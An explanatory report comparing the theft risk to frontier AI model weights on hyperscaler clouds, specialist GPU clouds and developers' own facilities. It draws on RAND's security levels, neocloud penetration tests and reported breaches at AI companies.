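# Whether hosting frontier AI weights on large cloud providers raises or lowers the risk of theft

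## What hosting weights on a cloud means and what to compare it with

Many of the companies that develop the most capable AI models run them on computers rented from cloud providers, chiefly Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, the very large general providers known as hyperscalers. Renting puts a model's weights on machines that another company owns and administers, but it also puts them under the protection of that company's guards, engineers and security staff. Whether this makes the weights easier or harder to steal depends on who is trying to steal them and where else the developer could have kept them.

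### Model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training and then uses to turn an input into an answer. For a frontier model, meaning one that matches or beats the best of its day, the weights fill terabytes of storage. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, focuses on them because they put the whole result of an expensive process into one object that a thief can copy. The report cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments in which a language model reads and writes. Newer models have long overtaken both of these, but theft remains attractive because training a model is still expensive and running a finished one is cheap by comparison.

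A thief still needs hardware to run stolen weights. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi K3 model, recommends 64 or more accelerators (specialised AI chips) for running it, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026). Most hobbyists couldn't get that many, but a company or government could with little difficulty. The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, though RAND thinks an attacker might infer this from the weights.

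A thief who has the weights can ignore the developer. Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, explained in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that monitoring customers' requests no longer helps once somebody runs the model independently, and that further training can remove its built-in safeguards. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that the thief could distribute the model without its safeguards at scale. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), compares stealing weights with stealing research ideas. Stolen weights can be used immediately without further research, while the value of a stolen idea depends heavily on the thief's own chips, data and engineers. A thief who lacks these might still sell the idea to somebody better equipped.

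Once model weights have been copied, nobody can recall the copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this problem for weights that developers publish deliberately. Websites can take the files down, which stops many casual users, but anyone who has kept a copy can use it or post it again. According to the report, stolen weights would pose similar risks, potentially without any of the mitigations. Authorities have some control over large models because these are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which the US telecommunications agency NTIA treats as a factor in how well takedown requests work. That may help against a criminal who rents chips from a law-abiding company, but not against a state with its own data centres.

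Two capable models have already leaked. Meta's Llama leaked in 2023, when Meta was giving it to almost anyone who asked. In 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers uploaded Miqu, a model Mistral had not released. Nevo did not regard either leak as a serious test of security, because neither developer was guarding the weights closely.

### Where the weights sit

During training, the weights change continuously and stay within a small number of tightly managed clusters of computers. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes how, to serve customers, the developer fixes a version of the model, copies it to accelerators in many places, and loads it into each group of chips when the service starts. The weights then stay unchanged while the chips read them again for every piece of text they produce, and a single deployment may answer millions of requests this way. The paper argues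 that fixed weights stored in many buildings on varied hardware give an attacker more chances than changing weights in a few. Jain, Go and Mahajan were building a defence for this stage, so they had reason to stress its dangers, but their argument doesn't depend on that defence.

Between training and deployment, the weights are kept in storage. The Atlantic Council (2026), a US think tank, lists the cloud services involved. Storage services hold the weights and the training data, and computing services run the model. Identity services control which people and programs can access the storage and computing services, and logging services keep the records that investigators need after an intrusion. A thief may therefore get to the weights without attacking the machine that holds them, for instance by obtaining credentials that the storage service accepts.

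RAND identified five environments in which a developer has to protect weights: training, research on the trained model, the developer's internal use, public service through an API (the interface through which customers' software sends requests), and deployment on the premises of another organisation that runs its own copy. One model can be in several of these environments at once, and securing the copy in one does not protect the copies in the others.

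### Who guards what

AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* divides security duties between Amazon and its customers. Amazon secures everything from the buildings up to the virtualization layer, the software that divides one physical machine among customers. The customer secures the operating system and applications it runs on top, and is responsible for its own firewall settings, encryption choices, permissions and staff training. Some duties, such as repairing flaws, fall to both, with Amazon responsible for its infrastructure and the customer for its own systems.

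The division of security responsibilities between a developer and its cloud provider depends on the service. A developer that rents a bare virtual machine is responsible for the operating system on it. If it instead puts a file into Amazon's storage service, Amazon manages the operating system and the platform, while the developer remains responsible for the data, the encryption options and the permissions. The security of the same weights can therefore depend more on the provider when they are in storage than when they are being used to serve customers.

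When a frontier developer hosts weights on a cloud, the provider is responsible for the buildings, the hardware, tenant isolation and the control plane. Tenant isolation is the set of barriers that keep one customer away from another customer's data and machines. The control plane is the provider's own systems for identity, keys and administration, which govern every customer's machines. The developer is responsible for its accounts, code and people.

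Sometimes it is clear whether the developer or the host has failed. The developer has failed if one of its engineers types a password into a fake login page, and the host has failed if a flaw in the virtualization layer lets a neighbouring customer read the weights out of memory. Fault is harder to assign in the control plane, because the host builds it and the developer configures it. If a developer grants half its staff permission to download the weights, that is the developer's mistake, even though the download runs through the host's systems. But if an attacker breaks into the host's login system and forges a valid identity, the developer's software would treat the attacker as an authorised engineer, even if all the developer's settings were correct.

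Jain and colleagues describe the same boundary from the tenant's point of view. The developer controls its virtual machine and the software that serves the model, but not the servers, the wiring between chips or the neighbouring machines, and it cannot audit the people who run them. Confidential computing aims to reduce what those people can see. It uses hardware that encrypts data on its way to an AI chip and stops the host's software from reading the chip's memory.

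### Attackers and security levels

A host that can stop a teenager may do almost nothing to stop an intelligence service. RAND therefore sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. It matched these with five security levels, SL1 to SL5. A system at a given level should be able to stop the corresponding class of attacker.

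| Class | Resources behind one operation | Example | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited skill, several days, up to $1,000 | A teenager running attack scripts from the internet | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | A lone hacker trying many companies to see which gives way | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with less money and real access | A ransomware gang, or a researcher who decides to copy the model | SL3 |
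| OC4 | A hundred specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state powers such as legal cover and the interception of communications | A state hacking group with orders to steal commercial secrets | SL4 |
| OC5 | A thousand specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with methods years ahead of public knowledge | Probably the nearest public case: the Stuxnet sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme | SL5 |

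Whether an operation is OC4 or OC5 depends more on how badly the attacking country wants the target than on which country it is. RAND estimated that the top cyber powers can each run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, but that they run only a handful at the OC5 level.

For each level, RAND also set out a benchmark listing the measures that a system at that level would probably need. The benchmark for SL1, the lowest level, includes the data centres of cloud providers, and RAND notes that organisations gain a variety of protections simply by using modern platforms. The SL2 benchmark includes ordinary good practice without gaps and keeping weights only on a limited number of monitored servers. It does not cover insiders, whom RAND considered one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

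At SL3, defenders assume that the attacker is already inside or knows something they do not. Staff work with the model through narrow interfaces that make copying difficult, and suppliers have to be about as secure as the developer. At SL4, software assurances are no longer enough at the critical points. Hardware limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, and four independent layers of defence protect them. SL5 requires eight layers and keeps weights on a network with no outside connection, except where the model is serving customers. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5 and that getting there would probably take help from national security agencies. Nevo's later IFP proposal, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, calls for a US national effort to reach it.

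A security level applies to the whole system around the weights, including both the host and the developer. RAND identified 38 attack methods in nine categories and warned that strength against one category does not make up for weakness against another. If an OC2 attacker could compromise a developer's laptops, the developer does not reach SL4 by renting space in a data center secure enough for SL4.

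The scale's lower levels deserve more trust than its upper ones. RAND built the scale from interviews with about thirty specialists in security and AI, who largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the higher levels. Some thought that SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others said that no system would seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Still, the scale has become the field's common vocabulary. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the definitions in July 2026, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that bases its planned security measures on RAND's report.

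### The alternatives

A developer that does not want its weights on a hyperscaler can realistically either rent from a specialist GPU cloud or run its own facility. Specialist GPU clouds, which the trade press calls "neoclouds", are newer, smaller providers that mainly rent out AI chips.

A specialist AI cloud and its customer divide duties in roughly the same way as a large provider and its customer do. The Atlantic Council cautions that these newer clouds may lack the mature security operations of the established ones. It also suspects that customers are tempted to take capacity first and worry about security later because AI chips are scarce. A developer that runs its own facility needs no outside host, but its own staff must guard the doors, vet the technicians, repair the firmware and run the systems that hand out keys.

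Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that perfect security doesn't exist, but better security does, and each improvement raises the resources an attacker needs. Nor can a developer take a model offline if it earns money by answering customers. A developer who learns of a break-in at a hyperscaler therefore also needs to know whether the same attacker, going after the same model, would have failed against a smaller cloud or the developer's own facility.

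A fair comparison changes only the host and keeps the model, the customers and the number of copies the same. A developer that moves its weights from its own building to a hyperscaler replaces one host with another, while a developer that keeps its building and also rents cloud capacity adds another place from which the weights could be stolen.

### A two-part model of the risk

A little arithmetic helps to keep the two sides apart. Let *d* be the chance, over some period such as a year, that a given attacker obtains the weights through a failure on the developer's side. Let *h* be the chance that the same attacker obtains them through a failure on the host's side. The weights stay safe only if both sides hold. If the two failures are independent, the chance that both hold is (1 − *d*)(1 − *h*), and so

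chance of theft = 1 − (1 − *d*)(1 − *h*)

This treats the two sides as separate routes to the weights, in line with RAND's view that different attack methods can often work independently.

The figures in this example are invented, because there is no frequency of theft to measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. In the example, *d* is 3%, and *h* is 4% in the developer's own facility and 1% at a hyperscaler. The chance of theft is then 1 − 0.97 × 0.96, or 6.9%, in the developer's own facility and 1 − 0.97 × 0.99, or 4.0%, at the hyperscaler. With these figures, hosting at the hyperscaler removes about two fifths of the risk.

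It cannot remove much more. With a flawless host, *h* would be zero and the chance of theft would still be 3%, because the total never drops below *d*. Against a stronger attacker the host matters less in proportion. Raise *d* to 20%, leave both values of *h* alone, and the totals become 23.2% and 20.8%. The move to the hyperscaler now removes about a tenth of the risk, and the developer would do better to look to its own accounts and staff. (A stronger attacker would presumably raise *h* as well, by an amount that differs from host to host.)

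A large *d* is easy to reach. Nevo gave the example of a developer where 50 employees can read the full weights, and the chief executive is 98% confident in each of them not to leak. The chance that nobody leaks is then 0.98^50, or a little over a third. The same calculation applies to a host's technicians if they can reach the weights.

The formula assumes that the two failures are independent, but they may well be linked. One undiscovered flaw in a widely used program could open the developer's systems and the host's on the same day. When failures coincide like this, the total falls, because some of the thefts counted under *h* would have happened through *d* anyway. However the failures are linked, the total must lie between the larger of the two figures and their sum. With the invented numbers, the total is 4% to 7% for the developer's own facility and 3% to 4% for the hyperscaler. Linkage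 changes the size of the hyperscaler's advantage here, and at the extreme could erase it, but does not reverse it.

The formula doesn't cover attacks that require both the developer and the host to fail. If the developer encrypts its stored weights and keeps the keys away from the host, a thief who breaks into the host's storage can't read the weights until the developer's security fails too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that real campaigns typically chain several methods, so such attacks are not rare.

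The more serious omission is that *d* may depend on the host. A cloud's ready-made tools for keys, permissions and logs could make a developer's own mistakes less common. But a cloud also has many settings, and a team that misunderstands them can expose its weights through mistakes that would have been harmless in its own locked room. On the invented figures, the hyperscaler remains safer unless the move raises *d* from 3% to about 5.9%. If the tools instead lower *d* to 2%, the chance of theft falls to 3.0%, about the same as with a flawless host and *d* still at 3%.

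## What a large provider's security organisation adds

The best argument for renting from a hyperscaler is that security has large fixed costs. A developer with its own data centre must pay the full cost of guards, firmware specialists and night-shift analysts, whereas Amazon, Microsoft and Google spread it across a huge number of customers. Most of that spending should lower *h*, the chance that a thief gets in through the host. Some may also lower *d*, because developers use the provider's tools for keys and logins.

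Many of the current figures come from Microsoft's progress reports on its company-wide security programme, the Secure Future Initiative. Microsoft began the programme in November 2023, after a China-based group broke into its email service, according to Petri's *Microsoft Reinforces Cybersecurity Commitment in Latest Secure Future Initiative Report*. Microsoft chooses what to count in these reports, so they are better evidence of what the company does than of how often attackers succeed.

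### Buildings, servers and keys

Stealing a disk or plugging a small spying device into a server requires physical access to the machine. RAND includes armed break-ins among its attack methods and cites a 2007 news story about masked thieves storming a colocation centre (a building where companies rent space for their own servers) in Chicago. Guards and locked doors should stop the lone attackers in OC1 and OC2 and deter most criminal gangs, but they do little to stop a technician who is authorised to be in the room.

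Thieves can also steal weights remotely. On a conventional server, an administrator who logs in to the virtualization layer can read the memory of customers' virtual machines, and so can anyone who steals that administrator's password. Amazon designed its Nitro servers to prevent this. Separate cards handle networking, storage and management, and Amazon says its staff have no way to log in to the host. Google puts a security chip called Titan in its servers to check the firmware at startup, which makes it harder for an intruder to hide beneath the operating system. A developer running its own facility can buy servers with similar firmware checks, but redesigning the server to shut out its own administrators would take much more work.

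Encryption protects stored weights, including forgotten backups, as long as the thief can't also get the keys. A key-management service keeps the keys apart from the data and releases them only to accounts with permission. The best-protected keys sit in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that encrypts and decrypts data internally so the keys never leave it. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) describes one for cloud and AI workloads, Azure Integrated HSM, whose firmware and drivers the company publishes.

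A key-management service helps much less once a thief has taken over an engineer's account, because it releases the key to any account with the right permission. The service may still reduce the developer's own mistakes. RAND advised organisations whose security spending is nearer SL1 or SL2 to use existing security infrastructure unmodified, since home-made replacements are more likely to add flaws than to remove them. But a developer can also buy key-management products to run in its own building, so this advice supports bought tools rather than cloud hosting in particular.

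### Patches and logins

The easiest way into a system is usually through a flaw that the software's maker has fixed but the victim has not yet patched. OC1 attackers depend on such flaws because they can't find new ones. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that the company's automated systems patch about 3 million vulnerabilities a month in containers, which package cloud programs with the software they need to run. It also reports more than 550,000 fixes to serious flaws in open-source software.

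These are impressive amounts of work, but they don't show how long each flaw stayed open. In its annual threat report, Microsoft (2026) itself advises defenders to shift from counting patches to measures such as how quickly they deal with a threat. RAND's SL2 benchmark sets a 21-day deadline for security updates on production systems. Nobody can check whether 3 million patches a month meet that deadline without knowing when each flaw became public. The provider's patching also doesn't cover the operating systems on virtual machines that a developer rents.

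Phishing is another attack that takes little effort. An attacker sends a provider's employee to a fake login page and reuses whatever the employee types there. Phishing-resistant login stops this by tying the login to the genuine site, usually through a hardware key or a credential stored on the device. Microsoft has it in place for 99.97% of its user-device combinations. This figure directly measures a defence in place and is probably the strongest in the report. However, an attacker may need only one of the remaining combinations, which would number 300 in every million.

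Microsoft also had a lot to clean up. It removed 1.4 million unused apps and withdrew public access from more than 732,000 resources. Each app removed is one fewer way in for attackers, but few AI developers would have had that many unused apps. Microsoft has also blocked 83% of its pipelines, the automated systems that build its software, from fetching packages from unapproved sources, though the other 17% apparently still lack the block. The block makes it harder for attackers to slip malicious code into the cloud through a supplier.

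### Watching for intruders

A provider that serves millions of organisations can detect attacks that no single customer could identify from its own records. Suppose a criminal gang uses one rented server to try stolen passwords against a retailer on Monday and an AI developer on Thursday. The developer sees only a login from an unfamiliar address, but the provider may already know that the address belongs to the gang. Microsoft similarly argues for combining records from devices, identities, email and networks, because some attacks can't be seen in any one of these alone.

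A large provider certainly has plenty of security data to work with. Microsoft (2025) said it processed 100 trillion security signals a day and analysed 38 million signs of risky logins. By July 2026 Microsoft had more than 350 detections on its own systems, over 100 of them added that year, and was shifting from recognising known attack tools to spotting unusual behaviour. Spotting unusual behaviour suits the theft of weights, since a thief who logs in with a genuine engineer's password may use no malicious software. The thief might still be noticed if an account that normally reads a few log files suddenly copies terabytes.

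Developers copy terabytes of weights for good reasons whenever they launch a model in a new place, so a host that sees a large transfer may need the developer to say whether it is legitimate. None of the published counts shows what share of intrusions the provider catches, or how soon it catches them.

Watching many customers at once probably helps less against a state. The gang in the example was exposed because it reused a server. RAND describes the most capable state operations as tailored to each target, and an OC5 team can use addresses and tools that no other victim has seen. RAND also wrote in 2024 that most advanced intruders of this kind stay in place for years before anyone discovers them.

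### Looking for unknown flaws

Patching cannot stop an attack on a zero-day, a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Large providers therefore pay people, and increasingly run AI systems, to find such flaws first. Microsoft has built a group of AI agents that examine a cloud service's code together with its identity settings, network layout and running state. They look for weaknesses that become dangerous only in combination, which a review of the code alone would miss. Its engineers confirmed more than 90% of the findings, so the system raises few false alarms, but the figure doesn't measure how many flaws it overlooks.

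According to the Atlantic Council, Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for unknown flaws, reported 20 vulnerabilities in popular open-source packages that an AI agent had found and reproduced without human help. This work makes the cloud safer, but a developer running the same packages in its own building also benefits if it installs the fixes. The cloud's advantage lies mainly in fixing flaws sooner and in finding those that exist only in the provider's own code.

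Providers also rely on outsiders to find flaws in their own code. A bug bounty pays independent researchers who report a flaw instead of selling or using it. The Atlantic Council reported in March 2026 that Google's cloud programme had awarded $3,574,399 over the previous year. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025*, the programme paid more than $3.5 million to 143 researchers in calendar year 2025, its first full year. Google processed 1,774 reports, some of which led it to change the architecture of several cloud products, which suggests that the researchers were finding more than minor mistakes. At one cloud hacking event in California, researchers filed 130 reports and earned $1.6 million, or about $12,300 a report, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*.

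Microsoft pays more in total than Google, but over a wider range of products. It paid over $20 million for 2,531 eligible reports in the year to June 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges*. That is about $7,900 a report across everything from Windows to Azure, so it isn't comparable to Google's cloud figure. Microsoft's hacking contest for cloud and AI products is a better match. ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program* says the contest drew nearly 700 reports and paid $2.3 million.

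Microsoft's total payout rose from $17 million the year before partly because the company changed its rules, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that its cloud became safer or more dangerous. The company made all its online services eligible by default, including new ones from the day of release (Microsoft, 2025). This matters for AI hosting because providers launch services quickly, and a new one might otherwise have gone unexamined. ITPro attributes more than $800,000 of awards to flaws that the old rules would have excluded. AI tools also increased the number of reports in the second half of the year.

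Amazon Web Services (AWS), by contrast, pays nothing for reports made through its vulnerability disclosure programme, though good contributors can earn a nomination to a private, invitation-only bounty, an Amazon engineer told The Stack (*AWS launches vulnerability disclosure program*). The AWS policy directs reports of flaws in Amazon's shops and devices to a separate public bounty. Public bounty totals therefore can't be used to rank the three hyperscalers.

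Bounties also work better against poor attackers than rich ones. Microsoft pays at most $100,000 for a cloud flaw, ITPro reports. RAND used $500,000 as an illustrative cost of buying or developing a way to take over the Chrome browser remotely. An OC4 operation with $10 million to spend could outbid the bounty many times over. The programme can still hurt such an attacker if a researcher reports a flaw the attacker was saving, but nobody outside an intelligence service knows how often that happens.

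Outsiders have trouble judging even how well providers find flaws. The Atlantic Council points out that bounty programmes are voluntary and that providers don't have to publish the results. Providers also don't consistently disclose cloud flaws they can fix without any action by customers. In 2024 Microsoft and Google said they would publish identifiers for such flaws, but only for critical ones. Even a customer who adds up the bounties therefore cannot tell what fraction of the serious flaws they uncovered.

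### Staff numbers

In February, Microsoft (2026) put its security effort at the equivalent of 35,000 engineers. In an earlier statement quoted by Petri, the company specified the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months, or about 31,000 years of work. This measures effort across the whole company, including Windows and Office, not the number of people guarding Azure.

A large cloud provider has more security staff than any AI developer could assign, and far more than the roughly one thousand specialists in an OC5 operation, the largest attack in RAND's scheme. But the attackers can all work on one target, while the provider's staff have to secure everything the company runs. Amazon Web Services advertises more than 200 services, each with its own code and settings. A developer's own facility could run a small fraction of that software. A provider's size therefore allows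 better defences but also creates more to defend, and we can't tell from staff numbers alone which effect is larger.

In July 2026, Microsoft said that only three of its security objectives had reached their target state, while three were nearly complete and twelve had made significant progress.

### How much credit RAND gives the cloud

RAND, a more independent source, judges that organisations gain protection "simply by using modern platforms and cloud providers". That judgement applies to SL1, and RAND's benchmarks for the next two levels show how much protection a standard cloud provides.

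| Level | What the benchmark asks of the hosting | What a standard cloud provides |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Most copies in guarded data centres of standard cloud providers | All of it |
| SL2 | Guarded buildings that only authorised people enter; encryption keys in a key-management system | The guarded buildings, and a key service that the developer must use properly |
| SL3 | A cloud network reserved for sensitive data; machines not shared with other organisations; at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints on every route in; routine sweeps for intruders and hidden devices | Not the reserved network: RAND gives AWS GovCloud as an example and rules out standard AWS |

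A developer can meet some of the SL3 conditions by paying for them. For instance, it can rent whole machines so that it doesn't share them with other customers. But it has to ask for this, and it still has to meet the rest of the benchmark itself, including training its staff and restricting who can read the weights.

The cloud therefore provides a minimum level of security. RAND says that SL1 is not enough to give reliable security against any but the most trivial attackers. A developer that would otherwise keep its weights on a badly run server gains a lot by moving them to a hyperscaler, because the provider's guards and patches stop attackers who would have got in easily. But the move is no reason to expect the weights to be safe from an intelligence service.

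How much a developer gains also depends on its size. RAND thought small and medium-sized organisations were probably better off relying on large, trusted platforms, while very well-resourced ones with higher security needs were more likely to benefit from adding their own tailored defences to existing infrastructure. The biggest AI developers can afford to do this, which weakens the argument that they need a hyperscaler's security staff. But a company that builds its infrastructure from scratch, rather than adding to what exists as RAND advised, has far more to get right.

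### The government-cloud argument

Amazon and Microsoft also run separate clouds for US agencies' Top Secret material. The government presumably demands strict controls on the companies' own staff, so the companies must know how to vet people, monitor them and keep any one of them from acting alone. Defenders of cloud hosting can argue from this that critics who show a host could, in principle, read a customer's weights should also explain which of the host's other controls would fail. These include locked-down computing environments, keys released only when needed and guarded buildings.

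However, most frontier weights are held outside the providers' Top Secret regions. Those regions are cut off from the public internet, so a developer could not use them to run an ordinary chatbot. Developers serve the public from commercial regions, where the machines connect to the internet and the host does not have to give every technician a security clearance. The type of region matters even at a lower level of secrecy under RAND's SL3 benchmark, which GovCloud meets but standard AWS does not, although the same company runs both.

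The reply seems right about the buildings, but skills and habits can still spread inside a company. Engineers who have designed staff controls for an intelligence agency may reuse some of them in the commercial cloud, and a small provider with no such customer has none to reuse. This is a reason to expect better insider controls at Amazon or Microsoft than at an average host, though it is an inference from who their customers are. To check it, a developer would have to find out which controls apply in the regions that hold its weights, who can override them and whether an outside inspector has tested them.

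Even government-grade security has failed against determined attackers and disloyal staff. RAND lists several US intelligence agencies among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite spending heavily on security.

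## How developers' own systems and smaller GPU clouds compare

A large provider's defences are a reason to use it only if they are stronger than those of the alternatives, which are specialist GPU clouds and developers' own facilities. The evidence on specialist clouds is recent and detailed, but the evidence on developers is patchier. Most of it concerns their accounts, staff and research systems, and very little covers data centres they run themselves.

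### Tests of specialist GPU clouds

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres, rates GPU clouds for the companies that rent from them. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes the firm's latest tests, which ran from April to July 2026. Twenty-five providers supplied 32 clusters for extensive testing. The testers worked from inside rented accounts and checked whether they could see or reach anyone else's machines.

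They were imitating a fairly weak attacker. They did not look for new flaws, relying instead on public descriptions of known ones, some more than three years old, along with their own experience and AI models that anyone can use. An attacker at OC2, RAND's category for a lone capable professional, could probably do the same. The attacker would also need an account with the provider, which usually takes little more than money.

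On one provider's network, the testers could list 532 hostnames and endpoints, including other customers' machines, and they stopped there. The provider had given them a private section of the network but left the shared default section switched on. This finding seems to date from November 2025, before the main round of testing, and the provider said it had fixed the fault by the end of that year. Its marketing team twice asked SemiAnalysis to remove or rephrase the sentence about the fault. At another provider, the testers could see 80 machines on the network but couldn't connect their own four to each other. That provider said it had rushed to get the cluster ready for them.

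A badly built monitoring system at a third provider exposed more than machine names. The testers' dashboard mistakenly showed them another customer's machine, and they then found that the dashboard separated customers only in what it displayed. The credential behind it could read the logs and measurements of every customer, including banks, telecoms companies, AI research institutions and a national intelligence agency. The testers could see project names, how full each directory was and how many requests a model was answering. A thief could use this to work out which machines were worth attacking. The provider fixed the fault within a week.

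The most serious finding came from a provider that put several customers on the same servers under shared management software. Much of the software was more than two years out of date, and the network rules meant to separate customers didn't work properly. The testers found three possible ways to take over another customer's systems and got one working in an afternoon. To avoid harming a real customer, they had the provider set up a second account for them, then used their first account to run their own code in the second.

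Anyone who can run code with enough privileges on a machine that serves a model can normally copy the weights loaded there. One real customer sharing those servers sold access to openly published models, so its weights were not secret. If a developer with a closed model had been in the same position, one competent person with a rented account could have stolen it. The provider needed several reminders and took a few months to fix the problem, mainly by upgrading the software and following its maker's recommendations.

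The maker, vCluster, confirms most of this in *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026). It says the provider had chosen a setup meant for departments of a single company, which more or less trust each other. CoreWeave, a large specialist cloud, once used a similar design and then built a replacement from scratch, which "took years and a big team". vCluster's sales claim is that operators can now get strong isolation in days with its newer product. CoreWeave's history helps explain why young clouds get this wrong, since most are designing tenant isolation for the first time while under pressure to start earning money from expensive chips.

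### Limits of the tests

Nanos and colleagues don't name the providers where they got from one customer's environment into another's, and they don't say how many of the 25 had each fault. Much of their account would fit one provider with a terrible design and 24 with small lapses, but it would also fit considerably worse security across the group. A developer can use the tests to decide what to ask a specialist cloud, but not to calculate the chance that a given one would fail.

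The providers also cooperated. Those with the worst security may have declined to take part, which would make smaller clouds look safer than they are. But a cluster assembled in a hurry for a reviewer may be less secure than the ones paying customers get. SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells research and promotes its ratings. Still, its findings are specific, and every provider either confirmed a fix in writing or let the testers verify one before the firm's 90-day deadline.

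The firm published no equivalent attempt to cross between customers at a hyperscaler, which is the biggest gap in the evidence for comparing hosts. Its results for Microsoft Azure concern software versions. In one comparison, Azure passed all four checks while an unnamed provider with a low rating failed all four. But the firm also found Azure running an NVIDIA driver older than the recommended minimum. Azure therefore looks better maintained than the worst specialist clouds, but even a hyperscaler can fall behind on patches for AI hardware.

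The firm's findings on routine maintenance give a somewhat better comparison. Only a handful of the specialist clouds tracked security notices automatically. The others largely patched on a fixed cycle of a month or longer. A provider on a monthly cycle would miss RAND's 21-day deadline for SL2 with any fix released early in the cycle, unless it made exceptions for urgent ones. Microsoft's patch counts don't show whether it does better.

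Together was the only specialist cloud SemiAnalysis knew of that paid outsiders for reporting security flaws. The others published a contact address at best. Amazon doesn't pay for reports to its cloud's disclosure programme either, so the lack of a public bounty doesn't prove a provider is careless. But Amazon has a large security staff looking for flaws in its own code, and a small cloud may have hardly anyone doing this.

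### Renting whole machines

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all rent chips from specialist clouds, according to Nanos and colleagues, so faults in these clouds can affect large customers too. But the leading developers don't rent the way the testers usually did. They take bare metal (whole physical machines without the provider's virtualization layer) and generally restrict the operator to read-only access, which removes some of the faults found in the tests but not others. The last column of the table is inferred from how each fault works, because SemiAnalysis didn't test it separately.

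| Fault found in the tests | What it could give another customer | Does renting whole machines help? |
|---|---|---|
| Only containers or virtual machines separate customers on one server | Control of a neighbour's software and data | Yes, because no other customer uses the server |
| Customers share the software that assigns work to machines | Names, credentials and sometimes control of a neighbour | Yes, if the developer runs its own copy of that software |
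| Weak separation on the network between servers | A list of other customers' machines, and perhaps a route to them | Not by itself, because the machines still share the network |
| Monitoring data for all customers behind one credential | Details of what each customer runs | Only if the developer keeps its monitoring data to itself |
| Machines passed from one customer to the next without a full reset | A chance to leave malicious software behind for the next customer | No, because the developer may inherit such a machine |

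The last fault in the table concerns the network card, which in many AI servers is a small computer with its own processor, memory and operating system. Wiping the server's disk doesn't wipe the card. If the provider leaves the card in its default mode, a customer with full control of the server can reach it and could change its software. The testers checked only a few providers for this and found at least one server where a customer could reach the card. A developer that rents whole machines therefore still needs the provider either to reinstall the card's software between customers or to supply new hardware.

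Read-only access is also weaker protection than it sounds. It stops the operator's staff from changing the developer's systems, but they can still copy the weights if they can read the storage that holds them, rather than only reports on temperature and broken parts. One provider in the tests had a single key that gave it full privileges on every server in the cluster. A frontier developer would presumably refuse such an arrangement, but a smaller one might not know to ask about it.

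Microsoft, Amazon and Google also rent capacity from specialist clouds, so a developer that contracts with a hyperscaler could still have its weights end up on a smaller company's machines. The developer should therefore find out who owns the building and who maintains the servers.

The tests give a developer that can't negotiate its own terms fairly strong reason to prefer a hyperscaler for protection against OC1 and OC2 attackers. They are much less informative about the biggest developers, which can demand whole machines and send their own engineers to check them. They hardly help in judging the risk from a state, because they show how the weakest clouds fail to protect against known flaws, and a state can look for unknown flaws in any system.

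### Intrusions and leaks at AI developers

A developer that leaves the cloud altogether has to rely much more on its own security team. AI companies have had several security failures, though none of the intrusions described here is known to have led to the theft of a frontier model's weights.

Early in 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of its technology from a staff forum. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024) attributes this to two people familiar with the incident, who said the intruder didn't get into the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its AI. The intruder therefore stole ideas but no weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that ideas are easier to steal because they exist in code, documents, conversations and people's heads, whereas a company can keep weights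 on a few secured servers.

OpenAI's executives told staff and the board in April 2023 that an internal forum had been hacked, but they did not tell the public (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*). The press reported the breach about fifteen months later. A developer or small cloud with no known breaches may therefore have had some that it did not disclose.

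Anthropic had three lapses within about two months in 2026, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a review from that June. In March, a misconfigured publishing system revealed information about its Mythos Preview model before the company was ready. Later that month, Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. In April, a group of unauthorised users reached Mythos Preview itself through access that Anthropic had given a contractor.

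The April incident is the closest of the three to model theft, but a developer can monitor and cut off this kind of access, which it can't do once somebody has the weights. The review doesn't report weights leaving Anthropic in any of the three cases. The cases show that the weak point is often a setting, a mistaken release or an outside worker's account, and moving the servers to a different building wouldn't have helped with any of these.

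Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for much of the AI industry, has also had intrusions. In one before the July 2026 intrusion, someone may have obtained secrets that customers had stored on Spaces, its platform for running AI applications, according to TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform*. The company revoked some access tokens and notified the people affected. A stolen token could in principle give access to a customer's private models, but TechRadar mentions no theft of weights.

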